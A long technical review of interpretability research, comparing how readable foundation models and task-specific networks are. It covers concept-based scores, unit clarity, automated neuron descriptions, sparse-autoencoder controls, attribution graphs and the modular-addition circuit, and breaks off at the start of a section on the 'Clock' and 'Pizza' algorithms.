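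When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet to recognise scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their concepts. All but eight of the other 117 switched to a concept with a similar shape, texture, colour or type of object. A unit for white dogs, for instance, became a unit for waterfalls. The number of object detectors fell at first and then rose, whereas it slowly declined in a network fine-tuned from scenes to ImageNet. If the clinic labelled the units of a pretrained encoder and then fine-tuned it on lesions, it would have to recheck the labels.

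### How much accuracy survives in concepts?

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability Can Boost Its Interpretability*, measured how much of a representation's useful information people can express in concepts. They start with a library of concepts, each with a vector in the network's representation space. The vector for a visual concept is the average representation of some image patches. For a verbal concept, they generate a phrase with GPT-3, use CLIP to score how well it fits each image, and find the vector that best reproduces those scores.

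With C as the matrix of concept vectors, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Multiply the representation x by every concept vector, which gives M numbers, Cᵀx.
2. Set a share s of these numbers to zero, starting with the smallest in absolute value.
3. Train a new linear classifier on what remains.
4. Divide its accuracy by that of a linear classifier trained on the original representation.
5. Repeat this for several values of s between 0 and 1, and take the area under the resulting curve.

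The area is the Inherent Interpretability Score. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a network that classifies 80% of images correctly from its original representation:

| Share of concepts set to zero | Accuracy using the remaining concepts | Divided by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.75 |
| 1 | about 0% | 0 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.04, so the score is about 0.87.

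Shen and colleagues computed the score for 14 networks from four architecture families. More accurate networks generally scored higher, most clearly within a family. For example, using only concepts lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 80.6% to 78.5% and the larger ViT-L's from 88.0% to 86.9%. The researchers conclude that interpretability and accuracy are positively correlated.

These experiments mainly compare stronger networks with weaker ones, rather than foundation models with task-specific ones. The weights came from Torchvision, a public library whose image classifiers were mostly trained on ImageNet alone. ViT-L may be an exception, because its accuracy is given as 88%, while Torchvision's ImageNet-only version reaches about 80%. The higher figure suggests that ViT-L was first trained on billions of Instagram photographs. But ViT-L is also larger than ViT-B, so its better result wouldn't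 isolate the effect of pretraining.

It isn't clear how much the score depends on the concepts being meaningful. The verbal library for ImageNet has 4,751 concepts, while ViT-B's representation has 768 numbers. Any 4,751 directions that span all 768 dimensions, even random ones, preserve the whole representation until the program starts setting numbers to zero. Scoring a library of random directions would show how much the meaningful ones add to the score.

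Dividing by the original accuracy can also inflate the score of a poor network. Suppose a barely trained network gets 10% of images right, 9.8% with half the concepts and 9% with a tenth of them. It would score about 0.92, more than the good network in the table. Shen and colleagues saw high scores at the start of training for this reason. They consider this harmless for finished networks, and later in training the score rose along with accuracy.

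Rotation doesn't change the Inherent Interpretability Score. The concept vectors are calculated from the representations and rotate with them, so the M numbers in step 1 stay the same. The rotation that removed 80% of the concepts Network Dissection found in AlexNet would leave this score unchanged. The score measures what someone could extract from a representation using a library of concepts, so a network can score well even if nobody can read its units.

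### How similar are the images that activate a unit?

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) returned to measuring single units in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. Their tool, SemanticLens, collects the images that most activate a unit, crops them to the relevant part, and uses a foundation model, usually DINOv2, to turn each crop into a vector. The unit's clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. To measure polysemanticity, the tool sorts the vectors into two groups, sums each group, and subtracts the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1.

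Suppose ten images activate a unit, five of cats and five of cars. Each image's vector has length 1, and the invented similarities are 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. There are 20 pairs within the groups and 25 between them, so clarity is (20 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.1) / 45, or 0.41. The sum of each group's vectors has a squared length of 5 + 20 × 0.8 = 21, and the dot product of the two sums is 25 × 0.1 = 2.5. Polysemanticity is therefore 1 − 2.5 / 21, or 0.88. If all ten images were of cats, with a similarity of 0.8 between every pair, the unit would have a clarity of 0.8 and a polysemanticity of 0.05.

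Among well-known ImageNet networks, ResNets had clearer units than vision transformers. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to ResNets' ReLUs, which tend to tie a high activation to one specific pattern. Transformers often lack ReLUs, so several signals can overlap in the same units. The narrow ResNet-18 was more polysemantic than wider networks, perhaps because it has too few units for its features, which would be consistent with the capacity argument.

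A more extensively trained version of ResNet-50 also had clearer units than the standard one. The standard network used a single mop-like concept to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog whose white coat looks like a mop. The more extensively trained one had a separate concept for the dog. But when the researchers trained networks on just 26 ImageNet categories, clarity fell with longer training. They suggest that networks may be more likely to overfit on such a small dataset.

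The researchers used the same small dataset to test directly how a task's breadth affects units. They trained four architectures on the same images, in separate runs, either to tell animals from objects or to name all 26 categories.

| Architecture | Clarity, 2 classes | Clarity, 26 classes | Polysemanticity, 2 classes | Polysemanticity, 26 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 37.4% | 44.3% | 85.3% | 91.9% |
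| ResNet-50 | 29.8% | 44.3% | 87.1% | 89.2% |
| VGG-13 | 35.1% | 42.2% | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 33.5% | 35.0% | 82.7% | 84.6% |

The broader task made units clearer in all four architectures, but it also made them more polysemantic in three. Both can happen if a unit's images fall into two groups that are each more uniform than before. Since the images were the same, the finer labels must have caused the change. This suggests that the lesion classifier trained from scratch may be less interpretable, because it had only seven labels. A general encoder isn't necessarily better, though, because this experiment didn't test training without labels.

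Dreyer and colleagues also examined a task-specific network that separates melanoma from other skin lesions. They matched its units with phrases using a version of CLIP trained on lesion images. Some units matched recognised signs of melanoma, such as a blue-white veil, while others matched rulers, plasters or red skin. The network relied strongly on plasters and red skin when classifying a lesion as non-melanoma.

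These labels were useful, but as with the saw feature in CoinRun, they explained only part of what the network did. The researchers removed 40 of the 512 units in one layer because they responded to such irrelevant things, but adding a red tint to the photographs still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma lesions by more than 20%. Only retraining on altered photographs made the network much less sensitive to the tint.

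### A program that takes the human test

Zimmermann and colleagues automated the two-image choice from the 2023 experiment. Their judge is DreamSim, a program whose developers tuned it to match people's opinions about which images look alike. For each new image, it calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call this difference Δ₊ for the image that really does activate the unit and Δ₋ for the other. The estimated chance of a correct choice is

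p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the researchers set α using a small part of the human data. If the two differences are equal, p is 0.5, the same as guessing. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 trials.

The score correlated at 0.98 with the human results when the researchers averaged over each network's units. Some of that correlation may come from mixing easy and hard versions of the test, since the human data cover nine networks under 14 conditions. For single units the correlation was 0.80, about as high as the noise in the human answers allows. The researchers also used the score to predict which units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 people would find easiest and hardest. People had not judged any of these units before, and 236 new participants found them easy or hard as predicted.

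Across 835 networks, average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The 2023 experiment found no relationship between the two, but it tested only nine networks and could easily have missed one of this size. The best units were about equally predictable in every network, and the differences came mostly from the worst units, some of which scored close to chance.

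All 835 networks had at least been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the survey provides little evidence about foundation models before adaptation. Wider layers within a network tended to score higher, which supports the idea that width helps, although other properties of those layers, such as their depth, might explain this. Bau and colleagues had already found that AlexNet gained many more detectors, at about the same accuracy, when they removed its fully connected layers and tripled the number of units in its last convolutional layer. Widening the layer further added few new concepts.

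### Networks that have learned nothing

Zimmermann and colleagues also tracked the interpretability of a ResNet-50's units over 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. The units scored well above chance before any training. Their average score jumped to a peak of about 0.93 after the first epoch, then slowly declined as the network's accuracy rose.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) offers a likely explanation. In an untrained network, simple properties such as colour predicted fairly well which images would activate a unit. After training, object categories predicted this better. A person shown nine brown images can correctly choose another brown image even if the unit responds to brown only because of its random starting weights.

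They also grouped similar activation patterns to look for more interpretable directions. Their measure resembles clarity because it averages the similarity between the five images that most activate a unit or direction. It matched human answers best in early layers. The directions were more coherent than single units even before training, so finding coherent directions in a trained network doesn't show that training produced them. An untrained copy of the network is a useful control, as it is for language models.

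### Why the measures disagree

The findings of Shen and colleagues and Zimmermann and colleagues can both be right, even though higher accuracy goes with higher scores in one and lower scores in the other. Suppose a strong lesion encoder stores pigment, hair and border shape precisely, but every unit mixes all three. A classifier that works from concept vectors would recover these properties and keep nearly all of the accuracy, but a person looking at one unit's images would see no common theme and guess badly in the two-image test.

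A unit's strongest images can also be coherent without letting a person predict its other responses. If they all show melanomas with rulers, the unit's clarity is high, but a person can't predict how it will respond to a melanoma without a ruler. The two-image test would not detect this problem either if it used only extreme images.

The 2026 human study tested whether people can locate and describe the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. None of these programs repeated that task, so the pretrained ResNet-18's higher concept count doesn't refute the study's results. The network may contain more detectable concepts without each one being easier to understand.

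Using a foundation model to score interpretability creates a further problem. CLIP defines the verbal concepts in the Inherent Interpretability Score, DINOv2 usually measures similarity in SemanticLens, and DreamSim is built from networks with CLIP-style pretraining. If the model groups images by a property that people don't notice, it will rate a unit as clear when people wouldn't. In one test by Dreyer and colleagues, foundation models found the odd one out among three sets of images more than 97% of the time, and people did so 85.6% of the time. The researchers point out that online workers often hurry, so the models may just be more reliable, but a measure of what people can understand still shouldn't give credit for distinctions that people miss.

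The danger is probably greatest when the network being tested resembles the judge. DINOv2 would presumably rate the images that activate one of its own features as very similar, yet people in the 2026 study had more trouble locating DINOv2's features than those of any other model. Checking a measure against human ratings supports its use only for the kinds of network whose units people rated. Dreyer and colleagues' participants rated only units from ResNets trained on ImageNet. The human data behind the Machine Interpretability Score include two CLIP models, so there is better reason to trust it for comparing foundation models with classifiers, at least for single units.

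## Do language models become harder to interpret as they grow?

Most of the evidence on language models also comes from automated scores, and nearly all of it compares larger models with smaller ones. Several researchers have used Pythia for these comparisons, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same mixture of text. Differences between the models therefore show the effect of size quite well. But they are only indirect evidence of whether foundation models are harder to interpret than task-specific networks, because every Pythia model is a foundation model.

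A larger model could be harder to interpret because each part is harder to describe or because there are more parts to describe. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it could widen with scale. The gap could widen even if every feature stayed as readable as before, though it would widen more slowly if a larger model used the same mechanisms for more of its tasks.

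### Describe, predict, correlate

Cunningham and colleagues took their automated interpretability score for SAE features from OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the team ran the studied model on 50,000 passages and showed GPT-4 the 20 that most activated a neuron. GPT-4 wrote a description and used it to predict the neuron's activation on every token of other passages. The team then correlated these predictions with the real activations.

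If aₜ is the real activation on token t, pₜ is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages, the score is

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(pₜ − p̄)²]

Suppose a neuron responds to years, and the test passage is "Opened in 1998 with 12 rooms". The neuron's activation is 8 on "1998" and 0 on the other five words. If the description is "years", GPT-4 might predict 10 on "1998" and 0 elsewhere. The score is then 1, because correlation ignores scale. If the description is "numbers", GPT-4 would also predict 10 on "12", and the score would drop to 0.63.

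Many neurons activate so rarely that a random sample of text would hardly test the description. The team therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random passages and passages that strongly activate the neuron. In a more demanding test, they put the predicted activations into the network and checked how much its output changed. Because this test took a lot of compute and the correlation gave roughly similar results, they mostly relied on the correlation.

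Most of the neuron descriptions scored poorly. GPT-2 XL, the version OpenAI studied most, has 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. Only a little over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8. Scores were lower in deeper layers, and Atkinson and Feucht report that scores fell steeply as the studied model grew. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, suggests that larger models may score worse because their later layers are harder to explain.

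These results are more than three years old, and some of the decline may have come from the method. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's, so a low score could mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern. A single neuron may also be the wrong thing to describe. When the team searched one layer for directions that were easy to describe, the directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favors the directions because the search adjusted them to raise this score, but it did find directions whose activity a short description could predict.

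### Some neurons become cleaner

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that different models have in common. They ran pairs of similar-sized models on the same 10 million tokens of text and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. They matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart, and they call the matched neurons Rosetta Neurons. The comparison covered four families of language models, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

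Larger models had more of these shared neurons, but the number grew more slowly than the total neuron count, roughly in proportion to that count raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with fifty times as many neurons has about ten times as many shared ones, so the fraction of neurons that are shared falls by nearly 80%. The growth comes from training, because untrained networks produced few matches and their number didn't rise steadily with model size.

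The shared neurons also became more selective on average as models grew, meaning that they pushed the output strongly towards a few tokens and hardly affected the rest. The other neurons stayed close to zero on this measure of selectivity. The researchers found a similar split in CLIP-style vision models, where they used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron had one thing in common.

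One shared neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters responds to JavaScript code. The researchers used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several languages. The F1 score, which combines the share of JavaScript functions found with the share of selections that were correct, was 0.98 out of 1. Another neuron that responds to JavaScript but has no counterpart in other models scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for choosing at random. Someone who labelled both neurons "JavaScript" after looking at a few strong activations would be right about only the first.

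### Why the clean share shrinks

Dravid and colleagues explain the split with a model of limited capacity, similar in spirit to the toy networks that produced superposition. They rank features by importance and suppose that the r-th feature is worth an amount proportional to r^−β, with β greater than 1. Let s be a measure of how cleanly the best neuron for a feature isolates it from the others. A network with N neurons then maximises

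Σᵣ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), with Σᵣ sᵣ no greater than κN

where wᵣ is the feature's importance and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a badly mixed feature helps a lot, while polishing one that is already clean helps little. In the best solution,

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and 0 for the rest

and the cutoff r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). Suppose β is 2 and the network gets four times as many neurons. The cutoff doubles, so twice as many features get clean neurons, but these make up half as large a share of the total. For features that already had clean neurons, 1 + s becomes four times as large. All the features beyond the cutoff stay mixed together.

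This would help explain why average scores could fall while the best neurons improve. A randomly chosen neuron in a larger model is less likely to be clean, but there are more clean neurons for someone who knows where to look. This also qualifies the capacity argument against foundation models, because a model can have too few neurons for its features and still have clean neurons for the features that matter most.

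Model size seems to affect what counts as important, even when the training data stay the same. In larger Pythia models, the shared neurons responded more often to code and mathematics and less often to ordinary prose. All the models were trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so the larger ones hadn't seen more code.

The measurements are limited as evidence about readability because they depend on how neurons affect the output or on another model's judgement, and nobody asked people to use the labels. The method also excludes clean neurons that exist in only one model. Nor does the average fall with size in every experiment. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports description scores of 0.565 for the narrowest of its ordinary small models and 0.667 for the widest, where guessing would give 0.5. A model built to keep few neurons active reached 0.866.

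### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

A researcher can also recover more features from the same model by training a larger SAE. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that this improves the tool and leaves the model unchanged. Comparing SAEs across models of different sizes should come closer to measuring the models themselves, but a control experiment casts doubt on the scores used in such comparisons.

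Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then repeated the procedure on altered versions of the same models:

| Version | Weights inside the network | Vectors that stand for the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised, token vectors kept | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned weights | Learned |
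| Randomised throughout | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned weights | Random, but always the same for a given token |
| Before training | The actual starting weights | The actual starting vectors |
| Control | Learned | A new random vector each time a token appears |

For each SAE, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe 100 features. They scored the descriptions with fuzzing, a test that takes less compute than predicting every activation. The language model is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens fit the description. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 50%.

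In many settings, especially in the larger models, the randomised versions scored close to the trained ones, while the control scored near chance. Scores also rose with model size in every version except the control. A rising score among trained models is therefore weak evidence that larger models have learned more readable features, because scores rise similarly in models that have learned nothing. Every SAE had 64 times as many features as its model had dimensions, so larger models also had larger dictionaries, and the researchers suspect that features become more specific as the dictionary grows.

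A random network can produce interpretable features because text already has sparse structure. Most words are absent from most sentences. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero features and D holds their directions. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The output is still a sum of a few directions with the same strengths, and only the directions have changed. An SAE can find these directions, including a feature for the word "bank" that was present before the network did any computation. The network's other operations are not linear, but small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that they preserve this structure and may even strengthen it. The control removes the structure by giving "bank" a different vector every time it appears.

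What did separate the trained models was how many different tokens activated a feature. If pᵢ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature that is active only on "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy stayed low in the randomised models but rose in the later layers of the trained models, which fits the idea that those layers have more abstract features. The control's features had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone is not a sign of meaning.

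Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess models, where SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones, and they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. A network has to compute that a knight is attacking two pieces at once, because this isn't written in any single move. A similar test for language would use features that no list of words could produce.

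### Random parts inside the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) puts the randomness in the SAE instead of the language model. It compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts had to stay random or nearly random, using trained Gemma and Llama models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Descriptions scored 0.87 on average with these restrictions and 0.90 without them. The restricted SAEs were nearly as good at isolating a concept such as sentiment in one feature (0.69 compared with 0.72), and as good at changing one fact about a city while leaving its other facts alone (0.73 compared with 0.72).

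How damaging this is depends on what remained random. The version that came closest to ordinary SAEs could still learn a great deal, because each feature's direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or higher. That limit allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to the starting point. By comparison, two random directions in the Gemma model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

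Fixing parts of the SAE completely worsened the results more. With fixed directions, one type of SAE explained 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for the ordinary version and 79% for the partly restricted one. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder, which determines when a feature is active, only about 30% of one SAE's features had a description that scored above 0.7. A high average score clearly isn't good evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses, though this doesn't show that training one is pointless.

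Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made by mixing 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they explained 71% of the variation, and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs found the common features and missed the rare ones, which could make a large model look simpler than it is. If larger models represent more rare things, as the shared neurons for code and mathematics suggest, more of what they represent may be missing from the features that researchers score.

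### Scoring without reading the description

The test passages can also reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of a small GPT-2 model on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. The site had cut its passages around the token that activated the feature most, so that token was in the exact middle of 91% of the positive examples. Chen tried a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. It was right 97.9% of the time, weighting positive and negative examples equally, compared with 83.8% for language models given the descriptions.

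The site doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the program's code. Under a more cautious assumption about where the marks fell in the negative examples, the rule scored 88.0%, still higher than the language models' scores.

Chen also compared GPT-4's predictions in the data of Bills and colleagues with a simple rule. The data files list each neuron's five most activating test passages first, and the rule predicts activity throughout those five and none elsewhere. On a sample of 400 neurons, the rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's. GPT-4 didn't see the passages in this order, so it can't have used the rule. But the rule doesn't distinguish between words within a passage, so a correlation of that size is weak evidence that a description captures which words the neuron responds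 to.

Chen found that descriptions still helped on passages cut at random places, where an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with descriptions shuffled among the features. Chen also found no evidence that the position clue changed which features ranked highest, although the test covered only 49 features. The most doubtful comparison is between a large model's score from one procedure and a small model's score from another.

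### Features that do most of the work

Averages can also mislead because SAE features aren't equally active. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) ranked features by dominance, each feature's average share of the SAE's total activation. Among thousands of features, the ten most frequently active typically account for about 8% of total activation.

Yes-or-no tests of a feature's description, such as fuzzing, don't check whether it distinguishes strong from moderate activation. Zhang and Wang instead gave a language model the description and three passages, and asked it to rank the passages by how strongly they activate the feature. Guessing would produce the right order one time in six. In an artificial test with 80 features, the ranking method scored the correct description higher than one that swapped strong and moderate activation for every feature, while yes-or-no scoring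 did so for at most 22.

The team evaluated more than 600 SAEs on models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. For the most dominant quarter of features, the language model got the order right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the others. The gap is small and didn't appear in two of the seven types of SAE, but it is unwelcome for anyone who wants to explain a model's main activity. Dominant features were also more likely to have near-duplicates. In one SAE, a feature active on "they" and another active on "he" or "she" had similar directions, so the single idea of a third-person pronoun appeared as two features.

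A smaller check on newer models found no clear trend with size. The most dominant features were less readable in 42% of the SAEs for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, 50% at 14 billion and 42% at 32 billion, compared with 65% in the main set. Chance alone would produce about 50%, so the problem may not exist in the Qwen3 SAEs.

Given these controls, an average score alone provides little support for statements such as "most features in this large model are readable." The score would have to beat those from an untrained copy of the same model, the same descriptions in shuffled order, and the best rule that ignores descriptions. It should also give more weight to the features the model relies on. The JavaScript neuron is better evidence than a high average because its label predicted which functions the neuron would select from a large collection that included many other languages.

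The controls also weaken the opposite claim, that large models have become uninterpretable. Bills and colleagues measured the decline with the same kind of score and had no untrained models for comparison.

### Do the same circuits appear at every size?

In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits for several simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, across 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete sentences like "After Priya and Sam had lunch, Sam passed the bill to". Models do this with attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. Some heads detect that "Sam" has appeared twice, some keep the model from repeating that name, and some copy "Priya" to the output.

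Models of different sizes developed the abilities, and the kinds of components behind them, after similar amounts of training. Individual attention heads sometimes lost their role later, but other heads took over and the overall method stayed the same. Larger and smaller models also tended to use the same methods.

For these tasks, a researcher could work out the method in a small model and look for it in a larger one. That makes large models easier to study than one would expect from their number of parameters. But Tigges and colleagues had to choose tasks that small models can do, so their result provides little evidence about abilities that only large models have, which researchers can't study in a smaller model first.

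### How to build an attribution graph

Anthropic's researchers developed a method in 2025 that doesn't require someone to pick a task and guess its circuit beforehand. An attribution graph shows which features led to which others as a model answered one prompt. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of the model that process each token separately. It has a dictionary of features like an SAE's, but it predicts what the model's layers will output instead of rebuilding the activations it receives.
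2. Run the model on a prompt and record where its attention heads look. Keep those patterns fixed, and add correction terms for everything the transcoder gets wrong, so that the combined system gives exactly the model's output.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to every later feature and to the output. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up.
4. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the answer, and group similar features by hand.
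5. Change some of the features in the original model and check that its answer changes as the graph predicts.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, its graph showed that features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with features for California made the model answer "Sacramento". The model evidently reached its answer at least partly by first working out the state.

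The researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those graphs show only part of the mechanism, because the correction terms are unexplained and the method doesn't show why the attention heads attended to the tokens they did. The one-quarter estimate comes from a single model and depends on the researchers' judgment of what was satisfying, so it can't show whether success becomes rarer as models grow.

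The transcoder may cause some of the failures. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through a language model's own neurons, without training a second network. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether verbs agreed with their subjects. On questions about cities, states and capitals, they found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as going from a city to its state. They could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activity.

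### One mechanism for several languages

Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the graphs contained the same features for smallness and for opposites, along with features specific to the answer's language. To measure this overlap more generally, the researchers compared passages with their translations and divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. For example, if a passage activates 100 features in English and 100 in French, and 40 are the same, the share is 40 out of 160, or 25%.

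Claude 3.5 Haiku had more than twice the proportion of shared features that a smaller model had, so it worked more like a single model and less like a collection of separate ones. This is some of the best evidence that growth can make a model simpler to explain relative to what it can do.

The comparison involves only two models, which may differ in more than size. Each also had its own transcoder, and a better transcoder might find more of the overlap that exists. Translations have nearly the same meaning, so it is natural for a model to use the same features for both languages. Arithmetic and film reviews have much less in common, so the result may not extend to a model's other tasks.

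Within a single task, though, sharing features across languages could matter in practice. A company that uses one model to sort customer complaints in five languages could find the features that represent a refund request in English, then test whether changing them has the same effect in the other four. With five separate task-specific networks, it would have to find the features again in each one.

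## When both kinds of network learn the same task, whose mechanism can be understood better?

Researchers have worked out how small networks add numbers and have looked for the addition mechanism inside large language models, so addition is a good task for comparing how well people can understand each kind of network's mechanism. Anyone can check the answers, and researchers can often test every possible sum.

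The explanations of the small networks are more complete. But this seems to be mostly because their task is small and mathematical, since narrow networks that learn harder tasks don't clearly have the same advantage.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. A clock adds modulo 12 in the same way, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 7 comes after 6. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

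The trained network places the numbers around a circle. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the positions of the two numbers using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This gives the position of the sum. For every possible answer c, the network then calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. It does this at five frequencies and adds the results.

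A smaller modulus makes it possible to follow the method by hand. Modulo 5, 3 + 4 is 2. At frequency 1, each step around the circle is 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The identities give

cosine: (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81

sine: (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) = 0.59

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is the position of 2. At frequency 2, each step is 144°, and the same method gives the second row of scores:

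| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score at frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both waves peak at the right answer and partly cancel everywhere else. With a modulus of 113, the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998 with a single wave, barely below the right answer's 1. Adding together waves of several frequencies widens the gap.

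### How the researchers tested the explanation

Nanda and colleagues found that waves at the five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. The network's MLP layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately, has 512 neurons. For 433 of them, a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the neuron's activity. When the team replaced all 433 neurons with their formulas, accuracy didn't change, and the loss rose by only 3%.

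The strongest evidence came from removing parts of the output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network much worse, but removing everything else lowered its loss by 70%, so the explanation had left out mostly noise.

The explanation also helped the team understand grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. This network's accuracy on new sums stayed low for most of the first 10,000 passes through the data and then rose sharply. The team measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies and found that the circuit had begun to form after about 1,400 passes. According to Barez and colleagues, a later account of grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one correctly predicted a new effect, called ungrokking, in which a network loses its ability to generalise. In their November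 2026 review, they still describe grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated this way of tracking a mechanism during training.

### From an explanation to a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations to prove how accurate a network is. They trained 151 one-layer transformers without MLP layers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers got 99.92% of inputs right.

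These networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most. Attention grows about 3.4-fold for each increase of 1 in the number. If the input is 12, 40, 7 and 41, then 41 gets about 77% of the attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest.

Without an explanation, proving a network's accuracy requires running it on all 17 million possible inputs. An explanation allows a shorter proof, but it guarantees less:

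| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.9% | About 140 trillion |
| Use the network's structure and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Also use how attention depends on a number's size | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The guarantee drops because an explanation never matches the network exactly. A short proof must assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way, even if they nearly cancel in practice. In some of the shortest proofs, this assumption reduced the guarantee to almost zero. Such errors could build up in many more places in a deep language model, and Gross and colleagues leave even networks with MLP layers to future work.

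*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method because it tests accuracy and simplicity together. According to the paper, a more faithful explanation leads to a better guarantee and a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues found some direct support for this. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was better for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

### One task, several algorithms

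A successful explanation of one small network may be wrong for another that learned the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many transformers to add modulo 59. They found that some use the method described above, which they call the Clock, while others use a different method, the Pizza.

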